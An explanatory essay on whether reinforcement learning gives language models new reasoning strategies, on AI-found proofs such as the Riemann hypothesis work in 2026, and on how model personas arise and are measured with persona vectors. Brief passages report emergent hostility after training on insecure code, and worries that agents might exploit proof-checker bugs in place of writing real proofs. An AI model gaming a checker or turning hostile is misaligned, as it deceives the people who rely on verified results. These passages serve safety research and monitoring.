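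The reason is that a successful solution can contain a bad step. Suppose a group of $G$ solutions has $n$ successes, and a certain kind of step occurs in $s$ of the successes and $f$ of the $G-n$ failures. In a simplified analysis, GRPO makes that step more frequent only if

$$\frac{s}{n} - \frac{f}{G-n} > 0.$$

If an invalid shortcut appears in two of four successful solutions and three of four failed ones, the difference in frequency is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so GRPO discourages the shortcut. Rejection fine-tuning never uses the failures, so it trains the model to copy the shortcut along with the rest of the two successful solutions that contain it. The extra shortcuts that GRPO found therefore came from better selection rather than more exploration.

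### Transfer to a pretrained model

The letters in the grammar are arbitrary, so the small model might just have memorized useful strings. To test this, Abdulsalam and colleagues had Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model with about 4 billion parameters, simplify circuits of logic gates. They replaced the gates' names with meaningless tokens so the model could not rely on what it had read about them. Then they taught it to remove one gate at a time and applied GRPO with a budget of 128 tokens.

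Before GRPO, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose plain solution fit the budget, but it rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at the four harder levels, respectively, within 16 attempts. All of these solutions used at least one valid macro step. The variable names changed from problem to problem, which rules out simple memorization. In the table, X and Y stand for any part of a circuit, and XOR is true when exactly one of its inputs is true.

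| Shortcut | Required during GRPO training | Correct uses on test circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The first three shortcuts all remove a part that is always true or always false, such as Y XOR Y, which is always false. The last one works for a different reason, and the model never used it. So the model extended what it had learned only to a closely related shortcut.

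### The ingredients have to be there

What the model learns beforehand also determines whether shortcuts appear at all. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often contractions followed one another in the random chains of the first training stage. When contractions were rare and scattered, reinforcement learning never reliably produced macro or parallel steps. In a control run, raising the total number of contractions but leaving them more scattered helped very little. The model needed practice carrying out several contractions in a row before it could learn to compress them.

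In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found a case where reinforcement learning never supplied what the model lacked. They used arithmetic in a system of 11 numbers with scrambled names. Some problems gave a starting number and a series of operations and asked for the result, which is easiest to find by working forward. Others gave the operations and the result and asked for the starting number, which is easiest to find by undoing the operations from the end. Before reinforcement learning, they showed a small model examples of forward reasoning, backward reasoning or a random mixture of the two.

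Reinforcement learning then used longer problems. Models that had seen only forward reasoning leveled off at about 60% accuracy, and those that had seen only backward reasoning at about 50%. Models that had seen both learned which approach suited which problem and reached at least 95%. The forward-only models would have earned more reward by working backward, but they did not discover that approach. Longer training might have changed the result, since these runs lasted at most 1,000 training steps and macro contractions in the letter task took thousands of rounds to become common. The experiment suggests that combining familiar steps is much easier than finding a different approach.

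Training on a teacher's solutions can also widen the range of problems a model solves. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues picked 20 problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts and trained it on a teacher's solutions before continuing with GRPO. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. However, the gain is poor evidence for emergence because some of the new reasoning came from the teacher.

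### Known ingredients, new combinations

The two sides may be describing the same process at different scales. Suppose a solution depends on ten unobvious choices, and the base model makes each one correctly 20% of the time. It then gets all ten right only about once in 10 million attempts. If training raises each probability to 90%, the model gets all ten right about 35% of the time. Training has only changed the probabilities of the individual choices, but the complete solution is new for practical purposes. Mathematical proofs are often new in a similar way, because they combine familiar ideas in ways no one has tried before.

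Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested how much accuracy depends on individual token choices. They ran a base model and its trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote each solution, but the researchers inserted the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. These insertions, at about 4% of positions, raised accuracy on one attempt from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%.

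Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, produced part of the gain, raising its accuracy to 13.2%. The later choices mattered more, and fixed rules did not reproduce them. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" after certain formulas cut its accuracy to 4.5%. In a sample of successful solutions, three quarters of the inserted tokens that changed the text made ordinary changes to the wording.

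So the base model could carry out nearly all of the reasoning once something else steered it at a few points, which supports the idea that the trained model relies on skills the base model already had. On these problems, most of the successful combinations of those skills were probably within the base model's reach too, but rare, because with 256 attempts it solved 61.6% of the problems on its own and the trained model solved 61.4%. The mixed system solved 67.5%, significantly more than the trained model, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance.

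Cheng, Huang and colleagues' *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) studied whole strategies instead of single tokens. For each of 240 questions, they sampled 16 solutions from a base model and 16 from its trained version. They then used a language model to group the solutions by route, meaning the main idea that leads to the conclusion. Exhaustive search and an algebraic derivation count as different routes, while two derivations that differ only in notation count as the same route.

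The average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, but 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a route that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 solutions to that question. In one programming problem, all 16 base solutions compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's solutions used binary search, which repeatedly halves the range it has to check. The base model had used binary search, a standard technique, on other questions, so training changed only where the model applied it.

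Sixteen samples are too few to show that the base model never takes a route. A route it takes 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in any of them, and a second batch of base solutions would surely contain some routes missing from the first. So even if every route was classified correctly, 12.7% is an upper estimate of how much was new to the base model.

Cheng and colleagues also found that training could raise or lower coverage at large $k$. On a planning task called BoxNet, where the base model seldom succeeded, training raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On several mathematics tests, pass@1 rose while pass@1024 fell. They proved that reweighting a fixed set of strategies can produce both results. For example, if training raises a strategy's frequency from 0.01% to 1%, its pass@1024 rises from about 10% to almost 100%, even though the base model already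 had the strategy. A rise or fall in coverage therefore does not show whether training created a new strategy.

The evidence best supports the view that reinforcement learning selects and combines steps a model can already take. In competition mathematics, a base model can often find the useful combinations within a few hundred attempts, but in the rewriting task they were too rare to appear in a thousand. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and many of the training runs were short, so longer training may do more for the largest models than these results suggest.

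### What sampling cannot prove

No number of failed attempts shows that a model cannot solve a problem. If 1,024 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. Pooling attempts across problems gives a tighter limit on the average success rate. The untrained model in the rewriting task failed every attempt at 32 problems on levels 4 and 5, which puts its average success rate there below about 0.01%. This is strong evidence that the solutions were out of practical reach.

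A language model gives every possible next token at least a tiny probability, so it could in principle write any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large number of attempts, even random tokens would eventually form a correct proof. A strategy can therefore be called new to a model only relative to a number of attempts and the sampling settings. Yue and colleagues, like many others, dropped the least likely tokens at each step, those making up roughly the last 5% of the probability. A method that depends on one of those tokens cannot appear in such a test, however many samples the researchers take.

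A base model's success is also limited evidence, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts may have used a different method from the trained model's. Researchers can partly get around this by calculating how probable one of the trained model's solutions is under the base model, instead of sampling until it appears. But this gives the probability of only one exact wording, and the same strategy can be worded in too many ways for anyone to add up all the probabilities.

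## New ideas in mathematical proofs found by AI

A language model that proves a theorem after people have failed for decades has not necessarily used a new strategy. If nobody had a proof before, the model cannot have copied one whole, but every idea in its proof might still come from older papers. In the letter-rewriting task, researchers could classify every step because they had a list of all the rules. Nobody has such a list for research mathematics, so judging a proof's originality takes people who know the field and have time to read it. In 2026 AI produced important proofs much faster than these people could read them.

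### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced 377 mathematical results. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the one that stood out was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which was then arguably the biggest open question in mathematics.

Both hypotheses concern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part, and returns another. The inputs at which it equals zero determine how far the primes stray from their average pattern. Let $\psi(x)$ be a count of the primes up to $x$ and their powers, in which each power of a prime $p$ counts as $\log p$. Then

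$$\psi(x) = x - \sum_{\rho} \frac{x^{\rho}}{\rho} + \text{small terms},$$

where the sum runs over the zeros $\rho$ with real part between 0 and 1. The first term is the expected count, and each zero adds an error. A zero with real part $\beta$ adds an error proportional to $x^{\beta}$, so the zeros with the largest real parts matter most.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all of these zeros have real part 1/2. The weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that their real parts are all at most some fixed number $\theta$ below 1. The total error is then at most about $x^{\theta}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Before October, nobody could rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1, which would make the error almost as large as the count itself. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) mentions that by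 late November, AI had shown the zeros lie at most 3/8 from the 1/2 line, which makes $\theta$ equal to 7/8. For $x = 10^{100}$, this limits the error to roughly $10^{88}$, compared with $10^{50}$ under the full hypothesis. Both are tiny next to $10^{100}$, which helps explain why Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that, in a sense, most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one.

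Number theorists who analyzed OpenAI's proof found that it connects existing concepts, although mathematicians had long expected a proof to require new ones. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas."

Some of the ideas in the proof came from tools that Dunn and Radziwiłł had built for another problem. In Georgia Tech's *Dunn's Research Contributes to OpenAI's Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*, Dunn says he didn't expect to see them there. The earlier problem concerned cubic Gauss sums, which add up the numbers $e^{2\pi i n^3/p}$ for $n$ from 0 to $p-1$, where $p$ is a prime. Mathematicians wanted to know how fast the total grows when they combine scaled versions of these sums for all primes below $N$. According to an earlier Quanta Magazine article, the conjectured answer was about $N^{5/6}$.

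The proof combined known tools in a new way. This fits the view that models mostly select and combine steps they can already take, but it also shows how much a combination can achieve. The tools were available to every number theorist, and even the people who made them had not used them this way. The combination probably came from the model. According to press reports summarized in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), OpenAI obtained most of its October results from a single prompt each. If this proof was one of them, there was little room for human steering.

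A related result also relied heavily on existing mathematics. Thorner (2026), in *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions*, ruled out zeros with real part above $1 - 1/6000$ for a large family of functions related to the zeta function. Thorner followed the strategy of recent work on a different question, Artin's primitive root conjecture. A system called AxiomProver generated and checked the proofs. Compared with that earlier work, the hardest part was translating older mathematics by Kazhdan and Patterson into a form a computer could check.

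Other AI proofs may contain more new ideas. OpenAI's October results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years. Moshkovitz found much of the text unclear, with many references to earlier work and little explanation, but thought the proof contained a bizarre new code (a way of representing information).

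Opinions can also differ about whether a single result contains a new idea. In August 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude proved a theorem about the zeros of the zeta function. Anthropic described the work as extending mathematicians' ideas. But according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, the number theorist James Maynard thought it seemed to supply a real new idea.

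### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found by working with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, the proof-checking language, with no readable paper. Lean's users and developers spent the next day checking it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports their full confidence that the proof is correct.

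That settles whether the hypothesis is true but doesn't show how original the method is. Alpöge also posted a short sketch of the argument, which made no sense to experts in the field, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. One of them wrote that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

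People have since started working this out, often with AI. McBurnett lists a rewritten proof of about 300,000 lines, roughly 1/58 the length of the original, and a 265-page explanation that AI systems wrote under a mathematician's direction. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide linked to the code, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that derive the hypothesis from it. The estimate limits how far a weighted count of primes can rise above its expected value, but not how far it can fall below. It has to hold throughout certain long ranges of numbers.

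The hard estimate uses a chain of theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. The chain is unusually long, with about $\sqrt{x}$ lifts, or about a million for primes near a trillion. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting this length and expects it to astonish other mathematicians. The long chain is a good candidate for a new idea, but specialists will have to find out whether a shorter proof needs it. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio saw the argument as drawing on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which suggests another, much larger synthesis.

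It is harder to tell how much the model contributed here than in the October results, because Alpöge guided Claude for months and chose the analogy they pursued. According to Quanta Magazine, the proof seems to have required Alpöge's expertise.

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof might be mathematics' Move 37 moment. DeepMind could estimate how likely a human was to play Move 37, but no one has a comparable estimate for a proof. No one can yet apply the novelty score used for AlphaZero's concepts to a proof either.

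### An algorithm whose authors credit the model

Authors can help by saying which ideas came from the model. On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. If three towns could be joined by roads costing 1, 2 and 3, the tree would be the two cheaper roads. In 1995, David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan found a method whose expected running time grows in proportion to the number of links, but it relies on random choices. The new algorithm achieves this speed without randomness.

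Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that they verified, simplified and clarified the result. Aaronson (2026) discusses the paper in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The researchers' statement is good evidence that the model supplied the ideas. It is weaker evidence that the ideas were new to the field, because the researchers know what they typed but not all the text the model had processed.

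The same post by Aaronson describes two proofs of Valiant's conjecture, which Anthropic and OpenAI released within hours of each other, also on November 23. The conjecture is that computing the permanent, a quantity calculated from an $n \times n$ grid of numbers, takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows faster than any fixed power of $n$. Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound of $\exp(\Omega(\log^{4/3} n))$ and OpenAI's gives $\exp(\Omega(\log^{5/4} n))$, where $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times." If the two systems worked independently, several models could probably have found the necessary ideas by then, as is often the case when two human teams reach a result at once.

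### What formal verification checks

The Lean communities checked four things in the Riemann proof. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Lean's standard library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code's final theorem was exactly the statement in the library. Several separate programs checked the proof's logic.

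The last step needed special care because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Breitner had seen no agent try this without being asked to, but still built a checker that comes with its own proof that it cannot accept a false proof. The communities used this checker on the Riemann proof.

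These checks don't measure originality, since a textbook proof would pass them too. Formal verification also may not cover the argument that people read. Torres describes a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. They showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. An expert might then admire an idea in the written proof that the verified proof doesn't use.

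### Searching the literature

A literature search can show that a seemingly new result was already published. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found existing solutions in the literature (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of the problems, had not known of those papers and so had listed the problems as open. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation," and Weil deleted it.

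An unsuccessful search is less conclusive, because the solution may be in an obscure paper, under different terminology, or in someone's unpublished notes. Methods are also harder to search for than theorems. A search for proofs of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis would not have found Dunn and Radziwiłł's work on Gauss sums, because that work solved a different problem.

Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by setting the problems themselves. Tao's (2026) essay *Mathematics in the age of AI* describes the First Proof project, which uses research problems whose contributors know the solutions but have never posted them online. In the project's second round, experts judged answers from four AI systems. On seven of the ten problems, at least one system gave an answer that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The systems could hardly have copied these solutions from the web,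 though they could still have applied published methods.

### Expert digestion

Terence Tao's essay is mainly about what happens after a proof exists. Tao divides the work into five stages: generating a proof, checking it, explaining it clearly, having other mathematicians accept and use it, and making it part of the standard theory. In the last stage, mathematicians connect the result to neighboring ones, and it gets what Tao calls "its right proof rather than its first proof."

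People find out what was new in a proof during these later stages. A first proof often contains detours, so a step that seemed original may disappear when someone finds a simpler route. It may also turn out to be a known technique under a different name. A step that looked like a routine calculation, on the other hand, may prove useful on many other problems. The quasi-Riemann proof has gone through some of this process, while the Riemann proof has only begun it.

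Tao says that AI writing makes it harder to judge whether a proof contains new ideas. It often explains trivial steps at length and covers the most interesting and novel ones too briefly. Human authors leave useful signs of difficulty, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which polished AI text may lack. AI texts also often fail to relate a result to earlier work, which readers need in order to judge its originality.

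Tao suggests that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can explain it in a clear, expert-level talk with correct attribution. He would regard a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete even after formal verification. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof should be something people can understand and share. These standards are reasonable given what mathematics is for, but we can't use them to judge whether the model found a new idea, because a proof could contain a brilliant idea that no human has understood yet.

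*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) also objects that Tao's stages start only once there is a claim to prove. For his 1936 paper on computation, Alan Turing first had to notice that a clerk mechanically following rules could be an object of mathematics. People had posed the Riemann hypothesis, Valiant's conjecture and the spanning tree problem, so solving them is little evidence about whether AI can think of new objects to study.

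### Do AI proofs take different routes?

Digesting a proof takes time, so some researchers have looked for differences between AI and human proofs that they can count. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had language models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* again, citing only definitions, basic assumptions and earlier propositions. The paper compares these citations with those in Thomas Heath's English translation using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in both sets combined. If one proof cites propositions 1, 2 and 3 and another cites 2, 3 and 4, the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5.

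Three runs of Claude Opus 4.6 had an average similarity of about 0.68 with each other but only 0.37 with Heath. About 40% of AI citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% in the human proofs. Yet about 68% of the Opus proofs followed the same logical path as the human proof at a different level of detail, while about 27% took a different route. GPT-6 Astra took a different route in 35% of cases and the newer Claude Fable 5.1 in only 7%, so more capable models do not necessarily depart further from human proofs.

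A proof that takes a different route may not be new, because people have written alternative proofs of Euclid's propositions for more than two thousand years, and Li and colleagues compared the models' proofs with only one version. Another AI system did most of the classification, though two experts reviewed a sample of the proofs it marked as different. The study is better evidence that models have a consistent style than that they have new ideas.

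### Credit and a disputed enzyme

Even when experts agree that a result is new, they may disagree about who found it. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit and responsibility for humans. But when an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers thought that no human should get credit for the solution itself, although Quanta Magazine quotes him as saying that the model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans." OpenAI signs its recent papers as a company, and Anthropic has listed Claude as an author.

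A dispute in biology shows how prior exposure can complicate claims that an AI found something new. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN in October that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it was more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested.

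Anthropic told *The New York Times* in September that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. If so, the Copenhagen team's conversations could not have reached the agents through training or through the biology team. Two groups searching similar databases could also find the same enzymes independently. But Mestre's point about guidance would still apply, because a person who tells agents which families of genes to examine has already done part of the discovery.

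A literature search could not have revealed the overlap, since the Copenhagen work was unpublished. What the enzymes do was still unknown in early October. Laboratory tests can determine that, but not where the idea of looking for them came from. The instructions Anthropic's staff gave the agents, together with dated records of the Copenhagen work, would be much better evidence of the idea's origin.

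## Where a model's consistent persona comes from

Li and colleagues found that when language models proved Euclid's propositions, the same model's proofs from different runs resembled each other more than they resembled human proofs. Models also have recognizable habits in ordinary conversation, where there is often no right answer. These habits, together with the traits and values a model shows, make up its persona. Developers design some of this persona and are surprised by other parts.

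### From many characters to one default

Learning to predict text gives a model practice at writing characters. Suppose that in a story, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue the story well, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that base models learn in this way to write as many different characters, including real people, fictional people and the AI systems of science fiction.

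A chatbot writes the lines of a character called the Assistant. A base model can already produce a rough version of this character if the prompt looks like a dialogue with a helpful assistant. Post-training then adjusts the model until a particular version of the character becomes the default.

On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Suppose 1% of the possible characters are malicious, and that malicious characters put a security flaw in half the programs they write, while the others put one in 1% of theirs. One flawed program raises the probability that the speaker is malicious from 1% to about 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. Training does not carry out this calculation, but the analogy helps explain why models trained to write insecure code that nobody requested also express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. When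 the training prompts ask for insecure code, the models do not become broadly hostile, presumably because following a request is not a sign of malice.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests the idea more directly. The researchers trained the model Kimi-K2.6 on stories in which helpers from elite universities had one arbitrary trait and other helpers had another. They swapped the traits in half of the runs to rule out an effect of the traits themselves. After training, the Assistant showed the elite helpers' trait in 44.7% of test conversations and the other helpers' trait in 13.0%. With larger training steps, the difference nearly vanished (26.5% and 23.3%).

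Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior the Assistant character explains. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no and then said the sum was correct, which few human characters would do. Marks and colleagues suggest this was a failed attempt to portray a consistent character. That may be right, but if every strange answer counts as a failed attempt, the theory that the character explains the model's behavior becomes hard to refute.

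### What developers design

Developers publish descriptions of the behavior they want, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Training a model toward such a description is called character training. Companies had not disclosed their full methods, so Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues built an open version in *Open Character Training* (2025). They used it to give three small models 11 personas, from loving to malevolent.

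For each persona, the researchers wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as one about being willing to joke about one's own mistakes. A larger model answered a set of prompts with the constitution in view, and the small model answered the same prompts without it. The researchers then trained the small model to favor the larger model's answers over its own. Next, the small model wrote 10,000 descriptions of its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on those too.

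To measure the result, the researchers told a model to choose one of two traits and adopt it without revealing which, then had a judge model infer the choice from its answer, rather than asking the models to describe themselves. They used 25,000 such choices to rank about 150 traits with Elo, the rating system used in chess. Before training, the three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44. After training on the loving constitution it was 0.87, so the constitution had overridden many of the differences between the models.

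The second training stage made the personas more stable. Maiya and colleagues had the original model write the first answer in a conversation and the trained model write the next. They then used a classifier to identify the intended persona. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier scored 0.79 out of 1 after the first stage alone and 0.95 after both.

These results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the model that judged the trait choices had also served as the teacher. Qwen 2.5 7B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to about 48% with both of the benign personas tested, although Maiya and colleagues conclude that benign personas did not reduce general ability.

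*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses a newer method that trains a model on the constitution in three stages. The model is trained first on invented documents that describe the constitution's rules, then on answers it wrote with the constitution in view, and finally using GRPO with a judge that rewards answers for following the rules. The traits this training aims for are designed rather than emergent.

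### What nobody asked for

Other traits surprise the developers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one to its source. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. The word was especially common in responses to users who had chosen the Nerdy personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore used the word about 78 times as often as other responses.

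In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The reward applied only to Nerdy conversations, yet the words became more common in other conversations at nearly the same relative rate as in Nerdy ones. OpenAI then found many examples of the words in the data it had used to train GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy setting. Some of that data came from earlier models, so a later model could copy a habit that a reward had started in an earlier one.

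Human raters can have a similar effect. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies words that a Llama model used much more after training on human feedback. In an experiment, people preferred texts with more of these words. The raters probably didn't intend to teach the model to favor these words.

Some traits appear without any known reward for them. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained why humans crave sugar, it wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues think the models fill in details about the Assistant from the human characters in their training text.

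How well the word "emergent" fits depends on the case. The Nerdy goblins were unintended, but training rewarded them, so they are closer to a design error. Their spread to conversations where the reward never applied is a better example. The best candidates are traits that appear together although training targeted only one of them, as when training a model to write insecure code also makes it hostile. The traits were already in the training text, but nobody specified which of them the Assistant would end up with, much as reinforcement learning can combine familiar steps into a solution that nobody wrote.

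Maiya and colleagues' constitutions seem to have had such side effects too. The constitutions listed only desired traits, yet the loving persona also became less arrogant. Elo scores are relative, so some traits had to fall when others rose, but that alone doesn't explain why the opposites of the desired traits fell most.

### Identifying a model from its writing

These habits are regular enough to identify a model. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each and tested it on 1,000 others. The classifier identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

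To find out which features let classifiers identify the models' texts, researchers altered those texts and trained new classifiers on the altered versions. They did the same with four smaller open models, both before and after post-training.

| Text given to the classifier | Five chat models (chance 20%) | Four open models after post-training (chance 25%) | The same four as base models (chance 25%) |
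|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| Words also shuffled | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Letters shuffled instead | 39.1% | 38.6% | 38.9% |
| Formatting only | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| Summarized in one paragraph | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |

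Shuffling the words in a response destroys its grammar and argument, but the classifier could still identify the model almost as accurately, so much of the difference between models lies in word choice. ChatGPT favored "certainly" and "overall", for example, and Claude used "the" and "and" less often than the other models. Word choice doesn't explain all of the difference, because accuracy stayed above 90% after translation replaced every English word. The models must also differ in what they include and how much detail they give, though translation may also preserve some of the layout. Even on one-paragraph summaries, which remove most of the layout and detail, the classifier did nearly three times as well as chance.

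Base models were already recognizable, so some of a model's identifying traits exist before post-training. Their formatting did little to identify them, which suggests that post-training adds most of the habits with headings, lists and bold type. The comparison is rough because the base models continued passages of web text while the other models answered users' requests.

A model trained on another model's writing can also pick up its quirks. Sun and colleagues trained two base models on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT, and a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. When they instead trained copies of one base model on answers from two different models, a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. An unintended quirk may therefore come from a competitor's model whose writing ended up in the training data.

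*Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) proposes calling a model's writing style an idiolect, the linguist's word for one speaker's way of using language, because the style is stable and distinctive and nobody selected it. The term is reasonable for style, but a distinctive style does not amount to a character, since people can recognize a model by its writing without learning anything about its values.

### Persona vectors

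To find out how a network represents traits such as malice or flattery, researchers compare its activations when it shows the trait and when it does not. Anthropic introduced the standard method, persona vectors, in 2025. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how it works. A model answers the same questions under two kinds of instructions, one that calls for the trait and one that discourages it. One question asks what to do with a neighbor's lost wallet full of cash. A judge model discards answers that fail to follow the instructions. The researchers average the activations at one layer over the remaining answers of each kind and subtract:

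$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}.$$

Here $\bar{h}^{+}$ is the average activation with the trait and $\bar{h}^{-}$ is the average without it. If a layer had only two activations, which averaged (5, 2) with the trait and (1, 2) without it, the persona vector would be (4, 0). The second entry is zero because that activation has the same average in both cases.

Researchers use the vector mainly to monitor the trait and to steer the model. To monitor the trait, they compute how far a new answer's activations $h$ extend in the vector's direction, which is $h \cdot v / \lVert v \rVert$. In the example, an answer with activations (4, 7) scores 4 and one with (1, 7) scores 1. A rising score during further training can indicate that the trait is getting stronger. Developers can also use the score to filter training data. To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of $v$ to the activations while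 the model writes and check whether the trait becomes stronger in the text.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, measured 53 traits in two open models with and without steering. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and steering added no more than 10 points. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as being resourceful, were natural in both models. Of 17 traits that a therapist might show, the same six were natural in both. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged all six desirable. None of the ten traits the psychologist judged undesirable was natural, but steering could still bring out nearly all of them, including a tendency to offer reassurance too soon. One of the two models graded the answers, including its own, though its grades followed the same pattern as another judge's on three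 traits.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied when such vectors form, using versions of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, saved at different points in its training. Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so the researchers had them continue descriptions of a character named Alex. The researchers could extract working vectors after only 0.22% of the training on text. These early vectors still strengthened the same traits when added to the activations of the finished assistant.

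The vectors kept changing. The earliest had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), and the vector for humor had barely formed by the end. Even so, the result supports the view that post-training works with traits the model learned from text, though it does not show that the Assistant's particular mix of traits existed beforehand.

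### The assistant axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked at whole characters instead of single traits. The researchers had three open models play 275 roles, including a reviewer, a jester and a ghost. Each role had five different instructions and the same 240 questions, for 1,200 answers per role. A judge model removed answers that did not fit the role, and the researchers averaged the activations for the rest to get a vector for each role. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on.

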